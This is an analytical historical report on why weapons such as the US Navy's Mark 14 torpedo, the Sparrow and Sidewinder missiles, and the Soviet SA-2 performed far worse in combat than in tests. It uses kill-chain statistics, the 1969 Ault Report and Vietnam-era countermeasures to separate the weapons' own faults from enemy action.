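# Weapons that passed their tests and failed against enemy countermeasures

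## What a weapons test measures and what an enemy can change

A countermeasure is anything an opponent does to make a weapon fail, whether with equipment, such as a radio jammer, or with tactics, such as flying too low for a missile to follow. Since 1940, armed forces have repeatedly fielded weapons that did well in trials and much worse against opponents who used countermeasures. In the late 1960s, the US Navy's Sparrow, a radar-guided missile for shooting down aircraft, had a 0.57 chance of working from start to finish in tests of newly built missiles, 0.23 in fleet firings at home with no enemy present, and 0.13 in combat over Southeast Asia, according to Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969). Most of the drop therefore had causes other than the enemy, and the first and last figures alone would not show how much the enemy contributed.

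### Kill probability and the kill chain

Kill probability is the chance that one weapon fired destroys its target, but people count it in different ways. Suppose fighter pilots get into five fights and pull the trigger ten times. Two missiles fail to launch, eight fly, and two of those destroy an enemy aircraft, each in a separate fight. The kill probability is then 25% per shot, 20% per attempt and 40% per engagement. If someone compares a per-shot figure from a test with a per-attempt figure from a war, the weapon will seem to have done worse in the war even if enemy countermeasures had no effect.

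A weapon has to get through several steps to destroy anything. For a missile, someone must detect the target, the missile must launch and guide itself close enough, the fuse must set off the warhead at the right moment, and the blast must do enough damage. Engineers call this sequence a kill chain. *Probabilistic Models for Military Kill Chains* (2025), by researchers at Virginia Tech and the Pentagon's operational test office, models each step as an event that either succeeds or fails, with any failure ending the chain. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is

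P = p1 × p2 × ... × pn

where p1 is the chance that the first step succeeds, and each later p is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the steps before it did. Because of that condition, the multiplication holds even when the steps depend on one another. It also means that testers learn about a late step only from the weapons that survived the early ones.

A hypothetical missile must complete five steps to hit its target, and each step works 90% of the time. The missile therefore succeeds only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵) even without countermeasures. If an enemy cuts the guidance step's success rate to 30%, the overall rate falls to 20%, and perfecting the other four steps would raise it only to 30%. If the same radar both detects the target and guides the missile, one jammer may cut two steps to 30%, which leaves an overall rate of 7%.

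Engineers who design aircraft to survive attack work on the same chain, and a tutorial from NDIA (2021), the US defence industry's association, describes most of their practical work as finding ways to "break" it.

The total alone, though, is poor evidence of what went wrong. The invented missile's total would also drop to 0.20 if damp storage, hurried maintenance and badly trained crews lowered each of its five steps from 0.9 to about 0.72. Distinguishing these causes from jamming requires records of each step, and combat seldom yields good ones. The reviewers at Naval Air Systems Command, for example, could not tell from the Sparrow's combat data whether the missile or the firing aircraft's control system had failed.

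### Conditions that testers choose and conditions that enemies choose

Weapons go through two broad kinds of testing, developmental and operational. Developmental testing, as the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes it, covers components, computer models and engineering trials of the system. In operational testing, ordinary military users operate the weapon in conditions meant to resemble combat. The aims the Council lists for operational tests include measuring average or typical performance, finding the worst flaws, and measuring performance in the most demanding scenario. It warns that a test designed for one aim may be ineffective for another. Planners also have to decide how to handle everything that might affect the result, including weather, terrain, crew skill, enemy tactics and countermeasures, only some of which they control.

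A headline test result is usually an average over the conditions in the trial, and the testers choose the mix of conditions. Suppose a missile succeeds 80% of the time against aircraft flying high and straight, and 10% of the time against aircraft flying low and turning hard. If nine-tenths of the trials use high, straight targets, the average is 0.73, which is accurate for that mix. But enemy pilots who discover that they are safer low and turning will fly that way whenever they can, and the kill probability will fall toward 0.10. It may not fall that far, because flying low burns more fuel, bombers still have to reach their targets, and a jammer has to be close enough and powerful enough to work. The worst test result is therefore a lower limit on the missile's performance across the tested conditions, and the missile may well do better in combat.

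The National Research Council recommended that every test result include a statement of uncertainty, and gave the example of a missile with a hit rate of 0.85 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.92. That interval accounts for chance in a limited number of trials, but not for the effect of a jammer that was absent from all of them.

An enemy can also change the conditions after seeing the weapon in use. To include enemy equipment in a trial, testers need equipment or people to imitate the enemy, based on whatever intelligence is available. *Test and Evaluation Resources*, part of the 2025 fiscal year report by the Pentagon's test office (DOT&E), lists many things that American ranges still need, including more and better imitations of modern radar, GPS and data-link jammers, and of the countermeasures that submarines launch against torpedoes. Some recent electronic-warfare programmes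 for ships had only two validated threat models available for their operational tests. The office also reports that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the United States can build validated models. More money would help with all of this, but testers still could not copy a countermeasure that the enemy has yet to invent.

### Guidance methods and how opponents defeat them

Which countermeasures work against a weapon depends on how it navigates. Inertial navigation calculates position from a known starting point and measurements of acceleration and rotation. It uses no outside signal that an enemy could jam, but small errors build up during the flight, and it can only guide a weapon to a fixed location, not a moving target. Many weapons correct those errors with GPS, whose satellite signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground.

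Homing weapons steer by energy that the target emits or reflects. A radar-homing missile follows radio waves that bounce off the target. In the semi-active version, which the Sparrow used, the launching aircraft sends out those waves, and its crew must keep the radar on the target until impact. A heat-seeking missile steers toward infrared radiation, mostly from the target's engines and exhaust. An acoustic torpedo steers toward a ship's noise or toward echoes of sound pulses that the torpedo sends out.

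Jamming covers a wanted signal with stronger radio noise, so the receiver loses it and the weapon has to use another means of guidance or miss. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as real, so the weapon may steer to the wrong place with no sign of trouble. A decoy is a false target, such as chaff (strips that reflect radar), a flare that gives off heat, or a noise-maker towed behind a ship.

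Evasion means manoeuvring after launch so that the weapon cannot turn tightly enough to hit or its sensor loses the target. Tactical avoidance starts before launch, when the opponent stays outside the engagement envelope (the ranges, angles, heights and speeds within which a missile can reach its target) or operates where the weapon cannot fire at all. Avoidance is easy to miss in the statistics because it produces no failed shots. A missile's kill probability can stay the same while its crews get fewer and fewer chances to use it.

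The people who run the weapon then respond, and any change to the weapon or its use that restores performance is a counter-countermeasure. Specialists have separate names for the electronic versions of these measures. The *EW Glossary of Terms* (2026) classes radar jamming and GPS spoofing as "electronic attack", and defences such as frequency hopping, in which a radio switches rapidly between frequencies, as "electronic protection".

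### Enemy action and the weapon's own faults

A weapon counts as defeated by countermeasures if there is documented evidence that it performed well in tests or early combat, that its performance then fell, and that enemy action contributed to the decline. Evidence of the enemy's part can come, for example, from captured equipment, the enemy's own documents, or a recovery in performance once the weapon's users dealt with the countermeasure. The enemy need not have caused the whole decline. Few weapons would qualify if that were required, since unreliable parts and poorly trained crews turn up in nearly every war.

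Extensive firing at the Navy's range in Newport had suggested that the US Navy's Mark 14 submarine torpedo was ready for war. From December 1941, however, submarine captains reported well-aimed shots that did nothing. The Mark 14 is not an example of a weapon defeated by countermeasures, because the failures came from faults in the torpedo itself. *Torpedoes*, a chapter by Buford Rowland and William Boyd in the official history of the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons office, describes three main faults. The torpedo ran about ten feet deeper than its setting. Its magnetic exploder, which was supposed to set off the warhead underneath a ship, sometimes went off too early. Its contact exploder often failed on a square hit, because the impact bent the firing pin's guides or pressed on the pin so hard that it could not move properly.

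Each fault hid the next one in the kill chain. When a torpedo passed far below a ship, its exploder had little chance to work or fail. Firings into nets proved the depth error in the summer of 1942, after Pacific Fleet submarines had used more than 800 torpedoes, according to Cox (2017), in *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*. Once captains corrected for depth, premature explosions became obvious. Submariners thought they were losing about 10% of their shots this way, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2%. Admiral Chester Nimitz then ordered the Pacific Fleet's submarines and destroyers to switch off the magnetic feature (on 24 June 1943 by Cox's account, 24 July by Rowland and Boyd's), which exposed the duds. On 24 July the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvoes exploded. The Navy did not fix the contact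 exploder until September 1943, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons.

Extensive testing missed the torpedo's faults. Newport's depth recorder measured water pressure at a badly chosen point on the torpedo, so it had the same error as the depth control it was supposed to check. When firings through nets showed a different depth, Newport trusted the recorder. Practice torpedoes carried lighter heads than war shots. Crews also set them to pass under the target ship to avoid damage, and nobody measured how far under they went. For the magnetic exploder, *Torpedoes* records one prototype that sank a submarine hulk in May 1926 and no further destructive test before the war. Cox adds that practice torpedoes carried a camera in place of the magnetic sensor, and that the Navy counted a pass beneath the ship as a success.

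None of these failures required a Japanese countermeasure. American crews reproduced the depth error with nets and the duds by firing into a cliff, which is strong evidence that the faults were in the weapon itself. Rowland and Boyd raise the possibility that Japan knew enough about the magnetic exploder to "overdegauss" its ships, altering their magnetism to upset the device, but they call the evidence inconclusive. If better evidence confirmed this, some of the exploder's failures would have to be attributed to countermeasures. Fear of countermeasures certainly did some of the damage. The Bureau kept the exploder secret from its own fleet so that no enemy could prepare for it, which also prevented crews from practicing with it, when they might have found its faults.

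### Failure at first contact and success that decays

When an enemy contributed to a weapon's failure, the timing of the failure helps explain why the trials missed it. First contact is a weapon's first sustained use against a particular opponent who is trying to defeat it. If the weapon does badly from first contact, the opponent probably already had suitable equipment or tactics that the trials left out or gave too little weight, so better trials might have revealed the weakness.

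Other weapons work well at first but become less effective as the opponent learns. Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, gave Congress an example in March 2024. In *Too Critical to Fail*, he said the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell had a 70% success rate when Ukraine first used it and 6% six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare. Even an honest test that correctly predicted the initial rate could have given no indication of the later drop.

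Ukraine's defence against ballistic missiles in 2025 is harder to classify. Missile Matters' *What Happened to Ukraine's Ballistic Missile Defense?* cites *Financial Times* figures showing that the interception rate fell from about 37% in August to 6% in October. Enemy action was clearly involved. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already confirmed that Russian missiles with enhanced manoeuvring were making Ukraine's American-made Patriot systems less effective, according to TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*. But an interception rate measures the share of incoming missiles stopped, not the share of interceptors that hit, so it will also fall if the defenders run short of interceptors or the attacker aims at places that no Patriot battery covers.

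## Air-to-air missiles over Vietnam and the Ault Report

Combat records are seldom good enough to separate an enemy's countermeasures from a weapon's own faults. The records for the Sparrow missile over Vietnam are a partial exception. In 1968 a Navy review under Captain Frank Ault split the missile's kill chain into stages and compared how it did at each stage in production tests, fleet firings at home and combat. Naval Air Systems Command issued the results, usually called the Ault Report, in January 1969.

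### Missiles designed to hit bombers

The F-4 Phantom, the main American fighter of the war, carried the Sparrow and a smaller heat-seeking missile, the Sidewinder. To fire a Sparrow, the crew locked their radar onto the target and waited a few seconds while the radar and missile settled. The missile then steered to keep the direction of the target's radar reflections constant, because two objects closing on each other will collide if the direction from one to the other doesn't change. Crews easily lost their radar lock near the ground, where reflections from the terrain hid low-flying aircraft.

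The Sidewinder needed no guidance from the aircraft after launch. A growl in the pilot's headset signalled that the missile's seeker had found a heat source. But the AIM-9B, used early in the war, could detect little besides hot jet exhaust, so the pilot had to get into a narrow cone behind the enemy aircraft. He also could not be turning hard at launch. Both missiles needed roughly 3,000 feet between the two aircraft. Otherwise their proximity fuses, which set off the warhead when a missile passes close to something, might have reacted to the launching aircraft.

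These limits mattered little against the bombers the designers had in mind. *Freedom's Flying Snake*, an account of the Sidewinder's origins, traces the Sparrow to the Navy's wish for a missile that could hit a large, non-manoeuvring bomber from as far away as possible. William McLean, who led the Sidewinder's development at China Lake in California, wanted a much simpler missile, but he also expected to use it against bombers. According to Invention & Technology's *Sidewinder*, he chose infrared guidance partly because he expected most bomber attacks to come from above 20,000 feet, where rain is rare and few clouds would block the infrared signal.

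Before the Phantom entered service, the Naval Research Laboratory's *Design and Development Program for F4H-1 and F8U-3 Weapon Systems* (Waterman, 1957) gave fairly cautious early estimates of how often the fighter would reach a position from which it could launch a missile. Against a target flying at the same height and speed (Mach 2), the chance was 46% from straight ahead, 52% from 30 degrees off the target's nose, and zero from 60 degrees. The estimates allowed for errors in directing the fighter and for the limited movement of its radar antenna, but left out many other difficulties. Waterman expected the probabilities to fall "markedly" in realistic conditions.

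Expectations for the missiles themselves were much higher. *Adapting to Disruption* (Angevine, 2020), citing later histories, reports that early development tests of the Sparrow produced kill rates of 80 to 90%, and that operational tests predicted hit rates of 71% for the Sparrow and 65% for the Sidewinder. These are chances per missile fired, whereas Waterman's are chances of getting to fire at all. Multiplying the two gives roughly one hit for every three interceptions, so even on the optimistic test results, a Phantom could not be expected to win most of the time.

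The tests were also easy. According to Angevine, almost all used drones that flew high and did not manoeuvre, and many of the drones carried equipment to strengthen their radar reflections. Technicians stored and maintained the test missiles with unusual care. When a missile failed, testers blamed poor maintenance or a badly run test, not the design. Excluding such failures is reasonable when estimating how a missile performs if everyone does their job, but it makes the estimate useless as a forecast of combat, because squadrons at war also have poor maintenance and badly run firings.

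### Combat results and the MiG pilots' tactics

In Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, 27 of 340 Sparrows (8%) and 29 of 187 early Sidewinders (16%) hit their targets. These figures come from *Why America's Mighty Military Doesn't Always Dominate the Battlefield*, published by the Washington think tank CSBA. In total, 56 of 527 missiles hit (11%), which fits the Ault Report's estimate of about one kill for every ten firing attempts.

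The record was somewhat better per engagement. American pilots fired almost 600 missiles in about 360 engagements, so one kill per ten attempts works out at roughly one for every six engagements. The machine-read text of the report has 560 engagements, which would make it one in nine, but that text has 3s and 5s mixed up elsewhere, and Scarbro's summary of the report in *Improve F/A-18 Super Hornet Training and Readiness with More Missiles* (2019) gives "nearly 360".

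North Vietnamese pilots in Soviet-built MiGs increasingly chose to fight where American missiles worked badly. From the first clashes in April 1965, American crews found turning fights with the old but agile, gun-armed MiG-17 dangerous. By 1967, Angevine writes, MiG-17s were circling at low altitude along the likely routes of American strike aircraft to draw Phantoms into slow, turning fights. Flying low put the MiG among ground reflections on the Phantom's radar. A hard turn moved the MiG's exhaust out of the Sidewinder's view and could take the MiG out of the Sparrow's envelope while the crew waited for the missile to be ready. Neither missile could be used at very close range, and the Phantom had entered the war without a gun.

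Ground controllers instead guided the newer MiG-21s in low, beneath American radar coverage, until they were behind a formation. The MiGs then climbed fast and made a single high-speed pass, often before the American crews knew they were there. From August 1967 to February 1968, the Americans lost 18 aircraft to MiG-21s and shot down only five MiG-21s. These tactics helped the MiG pilots avoid being fired on, so missile statistics understate what they achieved.

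American rules of engagement helped the MiG pilots. To avoid shooting down their own side, American crews usually had to identify an aircraft by eye before firing, which gave up the Sparrow's main advantage, a head-on shot from several miles away. By the time a crew could recognise a MiG, its pilot could often see the Phantom, and the two aircraft were nearly too close for the Sparrow to be usable.

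Even so, many missiles failed when the MiGs had done nothing special. Between 23 April and 11 May 1966, Air Force Phantoms tried to fire 16 Sparrows. Three never left the aircraft, and the other 13 brought down one MiG. An Air Force team investigating in Southeast Asia found that four of the misses had followed launches in ideal conditions, and it could not explain them.

The Pentagon's *Red Baron* studies gathered evidence from individual air fights. The first volume, the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group's *Air-to-Air Encounters in Southeast Asia* (1967), compiled the available information on encounters involving the Phantom and the Navy's F-8 fighter from January 1965 to 1 March 1967. According to Angevine, the Air Force concluded from this work that its central problem was MiG-21s attacking unseen from behind, and that better detection equipment would solve it. The Navy studied much the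 same war but looked more closely at the missiles and the people using them.

### Ault's five questions

In July 1968 the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Thomas Moorer, ordered Ault to examine the entire process by which the Navy acquired and used air-to-air missiles. Ault was to find changes that would improve results by a factor of three. Earlier reviews had each covered one part of the system, such as testing or training, and their recommendations kept recurring in later reviews with little visible effect. Naval Air Systems Command therefore set up five task teams to follow the missile through its whole life, each with one question:

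1. Was industry delivering a high-quality product, built to specification?
2. Were the support organisations ashore delivering a high-quality product to the carriers and forward bases?
3. Were ships and squadrons launching aircraft and missiles that were fully ready for combat?
4. Did aircrews understand and exploit the system, and was it properly designed for air-to-air fighting?
5. Was the repair and rework programme returning good missiles and aircraft to the fleet?

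Between August and November the reviewers visited factories, depots, air stations and carriers. They also brought more than 200 people to a symposium at Point Mugu in California, which produced a list of slightly over 200 problems. Meanwhile, Navy fighters fired another 12 Sparrows without shooting down any aircraft.

Ault had hoped to find a few large faults whose correction would quickly improve results, but his team found what it called a "virtual jungle of problems". A guidance unit sent back to the United States for repair took 270 to 296 days to return, and about 31% of the Sparrow inventory was in this pipeline at any time. In the newest Phantoms, the radar and computer that aimed the missile ran for only five to ten hours on average before failing. Their built-in test equipment traced a fault to a replaceable part just 18% of the time. Some squadrons had sailed with aircraft that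 had never fired a missile. The reviewers remarked that "missiles treated like bombs frequently perform like bombs", and found that loading crews, who also handled ordinary ordnance, had too little specialised training.

The Ault Report does not list enemy jamming or decoys among its main conclusions. The radio interference it describes came from friendly aircraft. If two Phantoms in the same formation transmitted on frequencies too close together, one could disrupt the guidance of the other's Sparrow or set off its fuse early.

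### Where the Sparrow failed

The report gives the chance of success at each stage of a Sparrow firing. In the table here, the third row combines the control system and the missile for all three settings because the combat data do not separate them.

| Stage | New missiles in production tests | Fleet firings in the United States | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft's control system works | 0.87 | 0.57 | not known separately |
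| Missile works | 0.82 | 0.65 | not known separately |
| Both of the above | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Missile does not misfire | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Aircrew fires correctly | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Fuse works | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| **Whole chain** | **0.57** | **0.23** | **0.13** |

The fleet and combat columns multiply to 0.226 and 0.128, which round to the printed totals. The first column multiplies to 0.561 instead of the printed 0.57, apparently because the Navy carried forward 0.72 for the first two stages instead of their exact product, 0.713.

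Because the stages multiply, their logarithms add, so the decline can be divided among them. The whole drop from production tests to combat is ln(0.57/0.13) = 1.48. The drop from production tests to fleet firings is ln(0.57/0.23) = 0.91, so 61% of the decline had already occurred with no enemy present. The same calculation for each stage gives the following shares.

| Stage | Lost between production tests and fleet firings | Lost between fleet firings and combat |
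|---|---|---|
| Control system and missile | 44% | 6% |
| Misfires | 8% | 10% |
| Aircrew | 2% | 23% |
| Fuse | 7% | −1% |
| **All stages** | **62%** | **38%** |

(The small differences from 61% and 39% come from rounding in the Navy's totals.)

Judging by the table, repairing the equipment would probably have helped more than anything done about the MiGs. If the control systems and missiles in combat had worked as well as new ones did in tests, and nothing else had changed, the combat figure would have risen from 0.13 to 0.27. Restoring the aircrew stage to its fleet level of 0.96 would have raised it only to 0.18.

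The three columns should be compared cautiously because they come from different sets of firings, and the combat column uses *Red Baron* data that probably include Air Force missiles as well as the Navy's. No row covers whether the explosion destroyed the target, which may partly explain why 0.13 is higher than the 8% hit rate for Rolling Thunder. The starting point is also debatable. New missiles worked 57% of the time in production tests, already well short of the 71% that operational tests had predicted, and the reviewers thought the production tests imitated combat poorly. If the decline is measured from 0.71 instead, about two-thirds of it occurs before any enemy is involved.

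### What the aircrew stage includes

Most of the loss between fleet firings and combat was in the aircrew stage, which fell from 0.96 to 0.68. This stage covers every kind of procedural and tactical error, including shots from outside the engagement envelope. Those shots had several causes at once, so the drop does not measure the effect of poor training alone.

MiG pilots fought low and kept turning, so an American crew might have the right range and angle for only a moment. The Sparrow missile took about 5.2 seconds to launch from the start of the firing sequence: 3.8 seconds for the radar and missile to settle and 1.4 more after the pilot squeezed the trigger. An aircraft turning at 10 degrees per second would change its heading by about 52 degrees in that time.

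The Phantom's design made the problem worse. Its computer calculated when to fire by assuming the target was a bomber flying high and straight. Its indications were unreliable against a MiG at low altitude, so crews had to judge the firing envelope by what the reviewers called "eyeball and intuition". The displays were also down inside the cockpit, so the pilot had to look away from the MiG to read them.

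Crews had little practice at making this judgement. Navy training in air combat had increased since the start of the war, but the Ault Report calls much of it wasted because it did not stress how to recognise the envelope at low altitude. The high score in the fleet firings does not show that crews had the skill, because firing correctly at a cooperative drone hardly required it.

One experiment helps separate these causes. Experienced fighter pilots from the Navy's test squadron VX-4 flew mock combat over an instrumented range at Point Mugu, and about half of their simulated missile shots were outside the envelope. These crews were better prepared than most and faced no North Vietnamese pilots, so a turning target and a Phantom without reliable launch indications were apparently enough to cause many bad shots. The reviewers still believed that practice on such a range, where pilots could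 learn afterwards which shots would have worked, would improve performance substantially.

The misfires probably had little to do with the MiGs, since the reviewers attributed them mainly to how engineers had adapted a missile designed for rail launch to a launcher that ejected it from the aircraft. The rest of the total drop, about 29%, came from the aircrew stage and a small decline in the control system and missile. Enemy tactics could therefore account for at most about that share of the decline in the missiles that crews tried to fire, assuming that missiles in Southeast Asia were in no better condition than those at home. This limit excludes the ambushes and the occasions when a MiG was too close or too low for anyone to attempt a shot.

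The reviewers did not settle how much the missiles' design was to blame. They called the missiles' optimisation for high-altitude bombers "a primary reason" for the disappointing results, but also judged that poor reliability and difficult maintenance appeared to have done more harm than design faults. Their stage data support the second judgement for missiles that were fired. The first is still plausible for the air war as a whole, because a missile suited to close fighting would have given crews many more chances to shoot.

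### Topgun and the other remedies

The reviewers estimated that their proposals would cost about $62.5 million at first and $20 million a year after that. Roughly two-thirds of the initial sum was for performance in the air. Among other things they recommended

- an instrumented combat range on each coast;
- a range indicator that pilots could see while looking out of the cockpit;
- two Sparrows and two Sidewinders a year for each Phantom pilot to fire in training;
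- freezing the designs of the existing missiles, so that engineers could concentrate on reliability;
- a new missile for close-range fighting, because no change to the existing ones would make them fully suitable.

The Ault Report also called for an Advanced Fighter Weapons School at Miramar in California, for which local commanders had already drawn up plans. This became the Navy Fighter Weapons School, better known as Topgun. Its first class graduated in April 1969, and more than 200 naval aviators had been through it by mid-1972. The school was a counter-countermeasure that left the missiles themselves unchanged. As Angevine describes the course, students flew against aircraft that resembled MiGs in size and performance instead of against other Phantoms. They practised using their missiles within the envelope, and instructors told them to prefer the Sidewinder to the unreliable Sparrow.

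Improvements to the Sparrow achieved little during the war. The AIM-7E2 version, which arrived in August 1968, had a much shorter minimum range and a better chance against turning targets, which should have helped in the fights that MiG pilots preferred. Crews fired 281 of them by the end of the war for 34 kills, or 12%. In 1972 two-thirds of all the Sparrows that the two services fired malfunctioned, so at most a third could succeed, however well they handled turning targets. According to CSBA, the overall success rates for the 1972 and 1973 campaigns were 11% for the Sparrow and 19% for the Sidewinder, and it was 1991 before a newer version of the Sparrow reached 51%.

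The Air Force put more of its effort into equipment. It first replaced the AIM-9B with its own heat-seeking missile, the AIM-4D Falcon, whose seeker had only enough coolant for two minutes after the pilot armed it. Less than three months after the Falcon arrived, commanders decided to remove it from their newest Phantoms. Adding guns was more successful. The first gun pods, in 1967, brought four kills in their first eight uses. In July 1972 the Air Force rushed a new Sidewinder, the AIM-9J, into service after tightly controlled tests suggested that it was more manoeuvrable and had a larger envelope. From September to December, crews tried to launch 31 of them. Four scored kills, 23 missed and four failed to launch.

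### Whether training explains the results of 1972

Large-scale air combat over North Vietnam stopped in 1968 and resumed in 1972. The two services had responded differently to their missiles' disappointing performance, then fought the same enemy with versions of the same aircraft, so comparing their results comes close to a natural experiment. The figures below are from Angevine.

| | Navy | Air Force |
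|---|---|---|
| MiGs shot down and aircraft lost before the halt | 9 and 6 (October 1967 to October 1968) | 27 and 24 (October 1967 to March 1968) |
| MiGs shot down and aircraft lost, January 1972 to January 1973 | 24 and 2 | 48 and 24 |
| Training against aircraft resembling MiGs | Topgun, from 1969 | first such squadron in October 1972 |
| Newest Sidewinder in 1972 | AIM-9G: 23 kills from 50 fired | AIM-9J: 4 kills from 31 attempts |
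| Missile behind most kills in 1972 | Sidewinder, 23 of 24 | Sparrow, 30 of 48 |
| Warning of MiGs | Red Crown radar ships, improved in early 1967 | Teaball intelligence centre, from late July 1972 |
| Pilots' combat tours | repeated cruises | one year or 100 missions |

The Navy's kill ratio rose from 1.5 to 1 before the halt to 12 to 1 afterwards. The Air Force's ratio was 2 to 1 after the halt, up from about 1.1 to 1 in the last months before it. Angevine writes that the Air Force's ratio declined, but that comparison uses a different starting point.

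A ratio that rests on two losses is fragile, since two more would have halved it. Still, the gap between the services in 1972 is probably not luck. If MiG kills and American losses had been distributed between the two services at random, the Navy would have had a record this good or better about 1% of the time. (This treats every aircraft shot down as an independent event, which flatters the evidence a little, because several can fall in one fight.)

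Training is the usual explanation. Scarbro, a naval officer, credits the Navy's renewed focus on air-to-air combat, and notes that more than half of Navy Phantom combat sorties between 1965 and 1968 were attacks on ground targets. After the war, Air Force Phantom crews also named the Navy's training programme as the first reason for its better ratio. Navy pilots returning from their second tour described their fights as "like Top Gun, only these guys weren't half as good". This testimony has some value, but pilots would find it hard to separate the effect of the course from that of a better missile or a timely warning.

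The table lists several such rival explanations. The Navy's AIM-9G succeeded in 46% of shots, but the Air Force could not use it because it did not fit Air Force launchers and electronics. The Navy's radar ships warned pilots of approaching MiGs within the ships' coverage. Air Force crews had also become less experienced. Pilots averaged more than 500 hours in their type of aircraft in 1965 but only 240 by June 1968, because the Air Force sent nobody back for a second tour until every pilot had done one.

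Some of these explanations for the Navy's improvement don't fit the timing well. The Navy had a good Sidewinder, the AIM-9D, from 1966 and better equipment on its radar ships from early 1967, and it was already sending pilots on repeated cruises. Yet from October 1967 to October 1968 it shot down only nine MiGs for six losses. By 1972 it had also started Topgun, trained the ships' controllers extensively in directing fighters, and moved from the AIM-9D to the AIM-9G. A better missile might explain more kills, but it does less to explain why the Navy lost only two aircraft.

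The Air Force's experience with Teaball is the best evidence that training was not the only thing that mattered. The centre combined intercepted MiG radio traffic with radar data and sent warnings to American pilots. From its opening to the end of the war, the Air Force's kill ratio was almost 4 to 1, with six losses, at least three of them while Teaball was out of action. The year's totals imply a ratio of only about 1.4 to 1 in the months before it opened, and Air Force training barely changed between the two periods. The numbers are small and other things changed during the year, but warning alone may have more than doubled the ratio.

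Training therefore probably accounted for a large part of the Navy's improvement, though the comparison does not show exactly how much. The effects of training and the missile may be inseparable even in principle, because Topgun taught crews to choose the Sidewinder and fire it within its envelope, and both habits raised the missile's success rate. The totals also do not show which types of MiG each service met, or how often.

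The Air Force eventually reached a similar view. Its first squadron of mock enemies began flying in October 1972, and in 1975 a group of officers pushed for large exercises, called Red Flag, over the test ranges in Nevada. Research had shown that most combat losses came in a pilot's first ten missions, and the exercises were meant to give crews the experience of those missions before they went to war.

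## Test and combat results of other guided missiles

The record of the SA-2, a Soviet surface-to-air missile used in the same war, helps test whether the Sparrow's record was peculiar to American missiles or to a navy that maintained them badly. North Vietnam fired thousands of SA-2s at American aircraft, and the Americans used countermeasures against them.

### The SA-2 over North Vietnam

Soviet engineers designed the SA-2 to destroy bombers that flew high and did not manoeuvre. It first shot down similar aircraft, including a Taiwanese reconnaissance plane in 1959, according to HistoryNet, and Gary Powers's U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union in 1960. Over North Vietnam its targets were mostly fighters flying low and turning, according to *Archie to SAM*, Werrell's history of ground-based air defence. It still began well there on 24 July 1965, when an SA-2 destroyed one of four Phantoms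 flying together at 23,000 feet and damaged the other three.

The SA-2 missile relied on ground equipment to find its target and steer toward it. *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, an official Air Force history by Nalty, describes how a ground radar called Fan Song swept one antenna from side to side and another up and down to fix an aircraft's position. The same antennas followed a radio beacon on the missile. A computer calculated where the missile and the aircraft should meet, and a separate transmitter sent the missile steering commands. About 1,000 feet from the meeting point, a signal from the ground armed the warhead, and a proximity fuse then set it off. The warhead could destroy an aircraft 150 to 200 feet away. In 1965 the SA-2 could not hit anything below 3,000 feet or within five nautical miles of the launcher.

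The number of missiles fired for each aircraft destroyed rose every year until the Americans stopped bombing North Vietnam in 1968. The figures for 1965 to 1968 are Werrell's, and the rest are calculated from his totals.

| Period | Missiles fired per aircraft destroyed | Kill probability per missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | almost 18 | 5.6% |
| 1966 | 35 | 2.9% |
| 1967 | 57 | 1.8% |
| 1968 | 107 | 0.9% |
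| Spring to autumn 1972 (Linebacker I) | 60 (2,750 for 46) | 1.7% |
| December 1972 (Linebacker II) | 71 (1,285 for 18) | 1.4% |

Some yearly figures rest on few losses. *A few words on the NVN SA-2 defenses*, a page by Humble Host on a veteran's website, lists 13 aircraft lost to the missiles in 1965 and 12 in 1968. Chance could have put either year's rate off by half, but it does not plausibly explain a sixfold change.

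Pilots learned early that they could dodge the SA-2. The missile was as big as a telephone pole and left a trail of smoke, so an alert pilot could see it coming on a clear day. He dived toward it, waited for it to change direction, then pulled up as sharply as he could, and the missile could not follow. Commanders forbade flying just above cloud, where a pilot would see the missile too late to do this. Warning receivers also helped. They detected when operators of the SA-2's Fan Song radar doubled its pulse rate, 30 to 40 seconds before launch, and when the guidance signal began, within four seconds after launch.

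Attacks on the launch sites went badly at first. On 27 July 1965, 46 fighter-bombers set out to attack two sites but, according to the CIA, hit the wrong targets. Gunners shot down three of them and two more collided. From November the Air Force sent out Wild Weasels, aircraft with equipment for locating the radars, and in spring 1966 crews began firing the Shrike, a missile that homes on radar signals. North Vietnamese operators responded by transmitting as little as possible, or by switching their radars on to provoke a Shrike launch and then switching them off. As a result, the Shrike's kill rate fell from 28% in 1966 to 18% in early 1967.

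The Air Force first tried jamming pods in July 1965, without success. In January 1967 it put a working version into service, carried under the wings of fighters flying in a set formation. SA-2 crews often had to fire at the source of the jamming, which showed them the direction of the aircraft but not the distance. In the first nine months of 1967, the Air Force's pod-equipped units lost five aircraft in the most heavily defended area of the North, while the Navy, which had not adopted the pods, lost about 20. Because those totals don't account for how much each service flew, the share of losses due to missiles is better evidence. The Air Force's share fell from 50% to about 16%, while the Navy's was about half.

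The Defense Science Board's *Report of the Panel on Tactical Aircraft* (1968) judged that the pod formation and the Wild Weasels were the two reasonably successful ways of getting through North Vietnam's defences. It noted that both were improvised during the war and that neither had been in the research and development plans.

Nobody has worked out how much each measure contributed. An Air Force officer thought electronic countermeasures had cut American losses by 25%, while a Navy officer thought 80%. The kill rate had already halved in 1966, before the pods entered service, which suggests that evasion and warning helped reduce it. The defenders' inexperience may also have contributed, since North Vietnam went from one missile battalion to 25 in a year. Poor reliability probably explains less of the decline. HistoryNet says, without giving a source, that 45% of SA-2 launches failed. Even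 if that is right, perfect reliability would not quite have doubled the kill rate, and reliability would have had to get much worse to explain the decline.

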